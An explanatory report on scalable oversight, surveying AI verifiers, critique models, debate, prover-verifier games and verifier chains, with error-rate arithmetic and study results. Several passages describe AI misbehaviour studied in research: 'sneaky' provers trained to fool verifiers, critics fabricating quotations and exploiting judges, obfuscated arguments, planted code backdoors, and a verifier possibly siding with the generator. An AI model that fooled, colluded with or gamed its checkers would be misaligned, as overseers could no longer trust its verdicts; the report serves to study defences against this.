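# Using AI verifiers to check AI work that humans cannot check

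## What is an AI verifier meant to add?

An AI verifier is an AI model or ordinary computer program that accepts or rejects work from another AI model, called the generator. Developers already use verifiers to pick out the good attempts when a model tries a maths problem many times. In AI safety, people also hope that verifiers will let them rely on work that nobody can check by hand. Using verifiers this way is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways that people, or weaker AI systems they trust, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

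### Relying on AI only where people can check

People who cannot be sure that an advanced AI system is reliable can still use it if they restrict it to tasks where they can tell, directly or with help, whether an output is right. These tasks make up the checkable range. Within this range, how the system works matters much less, because people can discard its wrong answers.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a demanding version, in which people build powerful AI that provably meets requirements they have specified. *Relevant limited AI* (Yudkowsky and alexei) considers a stricter one, in which the AI may output only formal proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple program checks each proof, reports a 1 or a 0, and discards the proof. If that program works, people can reliably learn that a theorem is provable, but little else. Yudkowsky and alexei point out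 that nobody has a plan for using only a list of provable theorems to avert a catastrophe.

Looser versions allow anything a person can review. They give up less, but that amount is growing. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the problem as two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time and experience. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are safe to hand over. When verification costs too much, firms still have an incentive to hand the task over without verifying the result. Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds.

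Some AI work is too long for people to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the proof is about 17 million lines of computer code with no human-readable paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read a hundred pages every working day would need about ten years to finish. Large code changes pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people already miss many bugs in code that other people wrote, and could not reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a model.

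Research findings are a third case. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) assumes that human review cannot keep up with AI output. It proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review for high-stakes claims. Sampling lets a reviewer estimate how much of a batch is wrong, but not which of the unread items are wrong.

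### What changes when something else does the checking

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof one day after its release, though nobody has read it from end to end. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Torres lists four things that the certifiers had to settle. The theorem as written in Lean had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis, the code had to run through Lean without errors, it had to prove that exact theorem, and no step could exploit a flaw in the checking software. None of these checks requires anyone to understand the argument, which is a separate and slow job. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results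 by how well mathematicians have understood them and puts the Riemann proof last.

A verifier is meant to let a person rely on work they can't follow, provided they have good grounds for trusting the check. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused verification, which examines the thing produced, from process-focused verification, which examines how it was produced. A verifier lets a person replace some output-focused verification with something closer to the process-focused kind, because they can study the checker while it studies the output. Carlsmith calls building outward in this way from what people can already verify "epistemic bootstrapping". The risk arises when the checker is used beyond the tasks on which people have tested it, since its error rates may differ there.

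Mathematics also shows that the effort needed to check work can fall sharply, and that this has been easier to achieve than the cost model of Catalini and colleagues suggests. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that it took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

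Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so the checker would have to be another AI model, and a person may still have to judge what that model reports. Critique methods build on Leike's hope that judging a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. But help from a model can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and a person who simply defers to the model cannot check any more work than before. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave non-experts long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and let them research the claims online, some with guidance from the same model. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

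### Why checking can be easier than producing

The case for verifiers relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. For example, recovering two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. John D. Cook (2024) uses this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* to explain why an unreliable generator can still be useful.

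*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, sorts tasks by how much easier they are to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with a thorough set of test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. Such preparation is harder for work that humans cannot check, because somebody has to know the answers or the right tests beforehand.

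Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If that holds, models will perform best on checkable tasks and be less reliable on the rest, which is where verifiers would need to be useful.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the asymmetry between solving and checking is mostly an artefact of the examples. Factoring and sudoku belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. The checker's task is harder because it must handle any program, while the producer can choose one they understand. Similarly, writing a secure program can be easier than establishing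 that a stranger's program is secure.

One reasonable reply is that a checker who cannot tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Someone delegating work needs a good chance of catching faults, not certainty about every possible submission. This works if bad submissions look obscure. It works much less well if the generator's output has come under pressure to look right, because the dangerous submission is then one that seems plain but is wrong. The disagreement therefore depends on whether somebody can reliably point out such a flaw, and whether the checker will recognise it when they do. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the belief that verifying solutions is generally easy, and says that if he shared it, he would regard delegation as viable in some deep and general sense.

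Language models also have an asymmetry between verifying answers and producing them, which has little to do with NP. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure, and whether it could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify first, and for a while could judge answers well above chance while producing almost none themselves. The gap usually closed with more exposure to the facts.

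Deployed models also showed this pattern. When asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. For winning lottery numbers, which few web pages repeat, there was no year for which generation and verification were both reliable. The advantage of verification thus seems limited to facts that a model has partly learned. It is hard to see how it would extend to a new research finding, which no training text contains.

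Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A user would not guess this from the models' own answers, and a verifier with this flaw passes work that is out of date.

### What a verifier does to the error rate

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. On those basketball scores, GPT 5.4 has a false acceptance rate of 12% and a false rejection rate of 20%. Many papers report the complements. For example, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a true negative rate (wrong outputs rejected) and a true positive rate (right outputs accepted).

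A user of the work cares most about precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 wrong. The verifier accepts 760 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so 760 of 800 accepted answers are right: 95%. Now let it accept 60% of wrong answers. It passes 120 of them, and precision drops to 760 out of 880, or about 86%. In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate f,

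precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The same formula is easier to understand as odds. The generator's odds of being right are 4 to 1, and the verifier's acceptance multiplies them by a/f. If the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the multiplier is 4.75 and the odds become 19 to 1. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, the multiplier is under 1.6. If it accepts 95% of both, the multiplier is 1 and the verifier adds nothing.

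| Generator right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| 80% | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% | 54% |

The lower rows matter because the tasks people most want to make checkable are hard, and the generator may well be wrong more often on them. Nearly half of the work that the same verifier accepts is then wrong. A stricter verifier can reduce this share. If it accepted only half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, almost 98% of the answers it accepted from the 80% generator would be right, but it would reject 400 right answers for every 1,000 generated.

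A verifier's false acceptance rate also depends on which model produced the work. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models as both generators and verifiers and found that the errors of stronger generators are harder to detect. A verifier that accepts 20% of a weak model's mistakes may have a rate closer to the one in the second row of the table when it checks a strong model's work.

### Four arrangements

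The simplest verifier is the same model, prompted to check its own answer. This can catch mistakes that the model makes on one attempt and avoids on the next. It cannot catch errors that the model makes consistently, as *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) stresses, because the model checks the answer using the same false belief that produced it.

Another choice is a weaker model that people trust. Recchia and colleagues describe the usual framing, in which a weaker trusted judge, human or machine, tries to get useful work out of a powerful model that it cannot trust. "Trusted" means that the judge is a reliable ally, but it is less capable, and the ability it lacks may be the one a verifier most needs. When Davidson and colleagues compared large commercial models with smaller models from the same families, the smaller ones had kept less of their ability to reject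 false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, so f in the formula worsens more than a.

A peer model from another developer avoids much of the loss in ability, and its different training may lead it to make different mistakes. The evidence that the mistakes differ is mixed. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on stock-market closing prices, but their failures coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. A peer could still catch most of the generator's errors despite such overlap. If each model fails on 10% of items, chance predicts shared failures on 1%, and doubling that leaves the peer right on 80% of the items that the generator gets wrong. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic, and warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence because blind spots correlate.

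The verifier can also be a program, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. It shares no training data with the generator, and a good one offers soundness, a bound on the chance that a false claim gets through whatever the generator does. A checker may still have a bug, so Joachim Breitner, in *Riemann con leche* (2026), recommends running several independent ones. The bigger limitation is that a program checks only what somebody managed to specify. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), expects formal checks to spread to security policies and to contracts that run as software, but someone who commissions an app may find that formally specifying what it should do takes as much work as writing it.

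### Four conditions for a gain

In every arrangement, the gain depends on keeping f low for the errors this generator makes. Among other conditions, the verifier must be able to recognise errors in work this difficult, and its own errors must differ from the generator's. Even a verifier with a good average record is no use against a mistake that both models make.

The verifier must also remain reliable when developers keep whichever outputs it accepts or train the generator on its verdicts. Both practices favor anything that gets accepted, including wrong answers that the verifier fails to reject. Finally, the verifier must have no reason to side with the generator. A model could recognize an error and still accept it out of some loyalty to the system that made it, and a low false acceptance rate on ordinary test questions would not reveal this.

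## How could a weaker model check a stronger one?

A weaker verifier needs help, most obviously from another strong model. In most proposals, a model about as capable as the generator does the hard part of checking, finding the flaw, and the weaker model judges what it reports. The proposals differ in what the strong model must supply and what it is rewarded for.

### Critique

The simplest help is a critic model that reads a question and an answer and lists what is wrong with the answer. A person or a weaker model then reads the answer and the critique before judging the answer. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the same work found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics.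 Whether critique keeps working as models grow depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. The training relied on people rating its critiques, but people can't tell whether a critique missed a bug unless they know where the bug is. So OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT.

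On planted errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, although the human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. People could see those mistakes, since they came from answers in which an earlier rater had already pointed out a clear problem. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless, which is better evidence that AI critics can widen the range of work that can be checked.

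CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more real problems but contained more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. A weaker judge may not be able to do that editing, because recognizing that a reported bug is not real can take the same understanding as finding a real one.

### Debate

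*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for the human judge. Two equally capable models each answer the same question, then take turns responding to each other in short statements before the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose flaws in its opponent's case. After training, people can use the answers without holding the debate.

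Irving and colleagues give an example in which a person asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person might never have thought of the passport, but can check how long an expedited one takes. The scheme depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

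A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge could gain. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a number with 1,000 binary digits, and Bob disputes her total. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count that far. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test. This takes about 1,000 steps, whereas a full count would cover about 2^1000 numbers.

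In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished answer can settle problems in NP, while one who watches a perfectly played debate can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that also includes questions such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms. In their small experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

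### Debate before real judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got encouraging results when they asked judges about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. With debate, model judges chose the correct answer of two 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time, and answers the judge's questions. Model judges then scored 54% and human judges 78%. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, as one would expect if arguing for the truth is an advantage when both sides can speak.

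These judges could understand the story, though, and only lacked access to it, so a debater could help them just by finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges on nine tasks. In six of them, including maths and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was often a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but it brought little or no gain over letting the judge answer alone on the six tasks where nothing was hidden.

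Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend, as a real generator would. When the judge heard only that model, the judge was equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong, so a and f in the precision formula were about equal and the verdict added nothing. With an opponent present, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often. This supports using a critic, even though debate did not clearly beat a judge working alone.

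Newer work helps explain the uneven results. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and on abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Their critic could agree with the proposed answer. For three pairs, debate cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, with little change in false rejections. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

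In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did less checking after seeing a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but anyone could test a pair for both properties before relying on the critic. They also found that removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, which suggests that a single critique without rebuttals is good enough when the models haven't been trained to debate.

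Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, arranging for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with a single consultant. The gain from debate is real, but picking between two statements at random would score 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall.

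One possible reason for such modest gains is that being right helps a model's case less than debate requires. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses conversations in which arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. When the listener was unsure to begin with, as the judges that debate is meant to help are, models argued for true and false claims with equal success. These conversations had no opponent to expose the falsehood, so they do not refute the central claim. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

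The original proposal was to train the debaters, which most of these experiments did not do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both the solver and the critic on competition-style maths problems. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the same judge without a critic and 77.3% when its reward was based on the known answers. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for longer with the critic than without it.

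Without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the accuracy lost by weakening the judge, so rebuttals may matter in training, although Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them without training. In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but it learned slowly. Its difficulty was in persuading the judge, since the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver also became more accurate in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

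### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can calculate which half is wrong. Debate fails if Alice can divide a false claim so that nobody can locate the error. Suppose she claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. He has to guess, and he will probably pick a range that contains no factor, in which case Alice wins. Barnes (2020) described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after it had arisen unintentionally in debate experiments.

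*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem with rules that let the honest side win using limited computing power, but debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large code change, they must document how and why every piece works, and they can no longer narrow the debate to one disputed point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the zooming in but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach something that a person can judge. Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses when she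 is wrong, in proportion to the size of that error.

A simplified case shows why Alice no longer gains by hiding the flaw. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that the whole claim is false, because he knows one of the subclaims is. He only needs to know how uncertain to be about each one. Similarly, a code reviewer who cannot find a bug can often say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

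Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining noticeably from wrong answers and needs only moderately more computation than hers. Second, an honest Alice earns a positive reward if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

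Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. A ten-step argument has a ρ of 10 if an error in any one step invalidates it. This suggests that the method suits accumulated evidence better than long chains of deduction. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones, so it produces more false rejections but not more false acceptances.

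The guarantees are also weaker in practice than they may sound. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only (1/ρ)^(d + 1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 1/256 of a point, which is a weak training signal. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem until three of the authors found and corrected the error.

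### Solutions written to be checked

Critics and debaters add material to an answer. Another approach is to train the generator to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes.

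Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems with known answers. The prover then practises a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The next verifier trains on examples from all the earlier provers, so it learns from the most convincing mistakes that a model as strong as the helpful prover has produced so far. This also gives the helpful prover an incentive to write in a way that wrong solutions cannot easily imitate.

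Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. One with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack the researchers tried after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fifth. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training never involved people. This is the most promising result, because the purpose is to make work that people can check. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting errors in the misleading solutions, but the researchers warn that the study's design may have been flawed.

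Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and the verifier stopped getting more robust when it had as much as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a somewhat weaker verifier can be better than an equal one.

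The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports no such tax when the work is divided between a solver, trained only for correctness, and a translator that turns the solver's answer into a form the verifier can check. A harder limitation is that Kirchner's game needs known answers to train both the prover and the verifier. For work that nobody can check, developers would have to train on easier problems and hope that the clear style and the verifier's skill carry over.

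### Guarantees against every generator

Kirchner and colleagues could test their verifiers only against the attacks they thought of. Strict soundness must hold against every possible strategy, so a good average score does not establish it. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the false answers in a test set, and the ones it accepts are all unusually long. A generator that makes every answer long could get far more than 1% of its false answers accepted. The 1% rate applies only to the mix of false answers in the test set, and the generator, or the process that trains it, can produce a different mix.

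Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what the stricter guarantee would require. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. In their version, a model makes a claim and a person repeatedly picks a detail to check. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence.

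Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes one check, whatever the model replies, and let δ be the highest overall chance of accepting a false claim that the person will tolerate. If q is the same for every check, the claim must pass enough checks, n, that qⁿ is no greater than δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound holds even if the model adapts its replies to everything that came before.

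Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement and checks one at random against the records. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random check misses it 99% of the time. Getting that risk below 5% would take 299 random checks, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. Random checking saves effort only where a false claim must fail a large share of the possible checks. One such task is checking a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). A person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, so five checks reduce the risk of missing it to about 3%.

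People also make mistakes while checking. If they carry out a check correctly with probability c, and in the worst case a false claim passes every botched check, the bound on its chance of passing one check rises from q to 1 − c(1 − q). With q at 50% and c at 90%, the bound becomes 55%, and the person needs six passed checks instead of five. But a mistake can also reject a true claim. Over six checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is 0.9 to the power of 6, or about 53%, even if the model answers every question well. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones, and for some tasks no number of checks meets both targets.

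A language model could replace the person as checker, but only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the generator uses. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges are known to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judges wrote them, and that a generator could exploit these biases. In simulations on hard science and general knowledge questions, they used a second model as the verifier. The answers it accepted without asking for revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. It also rejected most of the wrong answers that the generator was told to defend. These results are useful evidence about those models, but they are averages and don't give a bound that holds against every strategy. For most open-ended work, nobody has yet found checks with a known q.

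### Chains of verifiers

A verifier that cannot check a much stronger generator may still be able to check a slightly stronger one. People could use a model they trust to check the next model up, then use that model, once they trust it, to check the one after. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such a chain would work.

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning. They had models play four games against each other and gave each model one rating for the checking side and another for the opposing side. They then plotted both ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. The resulting lines show how much each side benefits from greater ability.

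If the checker has rating G in a game and its opponent has rating H, the checker wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of these probabilities. Each added step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculate the product for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and take the highest.

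For example, suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first checker, and that both sides gain one rating point in the game for each point of general ability. If the game favours neither side, checking the final model directly succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the check into two equal steps lowers this to 6%, because both steps must succeed and each does so only 24% of the time. Now suppose the game gives the checker a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Direct checking then succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps do best at 58%, followed by three at 56% and four at 52%. A chain therefore improves on direct checking only when the game already favours the checker.

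For the real games, Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted and obtained these success rates at a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | What the checking side has to do | Success rate with the best number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
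| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system under control | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the others, but it is barely better than chance, since a judge choosing at random would succeed half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap in ability grows, with debate levelling off near 50%. One encouraging debate result came from a test of common misconceptions, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, greater ability made little difference to either side. In the code game, greater ability helped the side planting the flaw more than the side looking for it, mainly because stronger models more often planted a flaw that worked.

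In every game, the experimenters had told a model to try to beat the checker, so these figures are not false acceptance rates for ordinary work. A generator that makes honest mistakes should be easier to check. On the other hand, Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. In a real chain, a model that people wrongly trusted at one step would be the checker at the next.

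## How many errors do AI verifiers catch?

Engels and colleagues measured how verifiers did against models that were trying to beat them. But most wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, and how many of those a verifier catches depends heavily on which model made them.

### Strong generators make mistakes that are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were small to medium-sized open models, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered maths (from school exercises to olympiad questions), college-level knowledge and logical reasoning. Each verifier received a problem and a solution but no answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

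The researchers rated a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty, but they accepted more of the right answers on easier problems. This seems to be because a verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare results. On a hard problem, its own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a right answer that doesn't match. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

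Verifiers accepted a similar share of right answers from weak and strong generators, but caught a much smaller share of the strong generators' wrong answers. In maths, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Its false acceptance rates were therefore 32% and 83%. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer. At the lower rate, 93% of the accepted answers would be right. At the higher rate, 83% would be, which is hardly better than the 80% without a verifier.

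Harder problems do not explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once. But weak and strong models made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models contradicted themselves, made arithmetic errors or stopped before reaching an answer, and a verifier can notice these mistakes without knowing how to solve the problem. Strong models more often overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently from there to a wrong answer.

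Better problem-solvers were generally better verifiers too. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard reasoning questions it fell below 50%, which can happen when a question has only three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. The verifier then rejects every right answer, and accepts a wrong one whenever the generator chose the same wrong option.

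Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, as filters for maths answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, and whenever the generator was strong. In those cases, neither verifier raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points. Weaker generators gained most. On fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Using a stronger verifier therefore seems to help little when the generator is strong, which is the case that matters for work humans cannot check.

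These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study shows a pattern rather than how many errors today's verifiers catch. The pattern held for two verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. They caught more errors on easier problems and fewer when the generator was stronger. All these rates are for single attempts, and wrong answers have more chances to be accepted when a developer samples many attempts and keeps one that passes.

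### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

Newer verifiers are much better at catching errors. Between January and April 2026, the project behind *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a law. The researchers could not afford to have skilled people review them all, so they set out to test whether AI models could. They drew up a classification of research errors, called CRED, and built a benchmark that measures recall, the share of known errors that a verifier finds.

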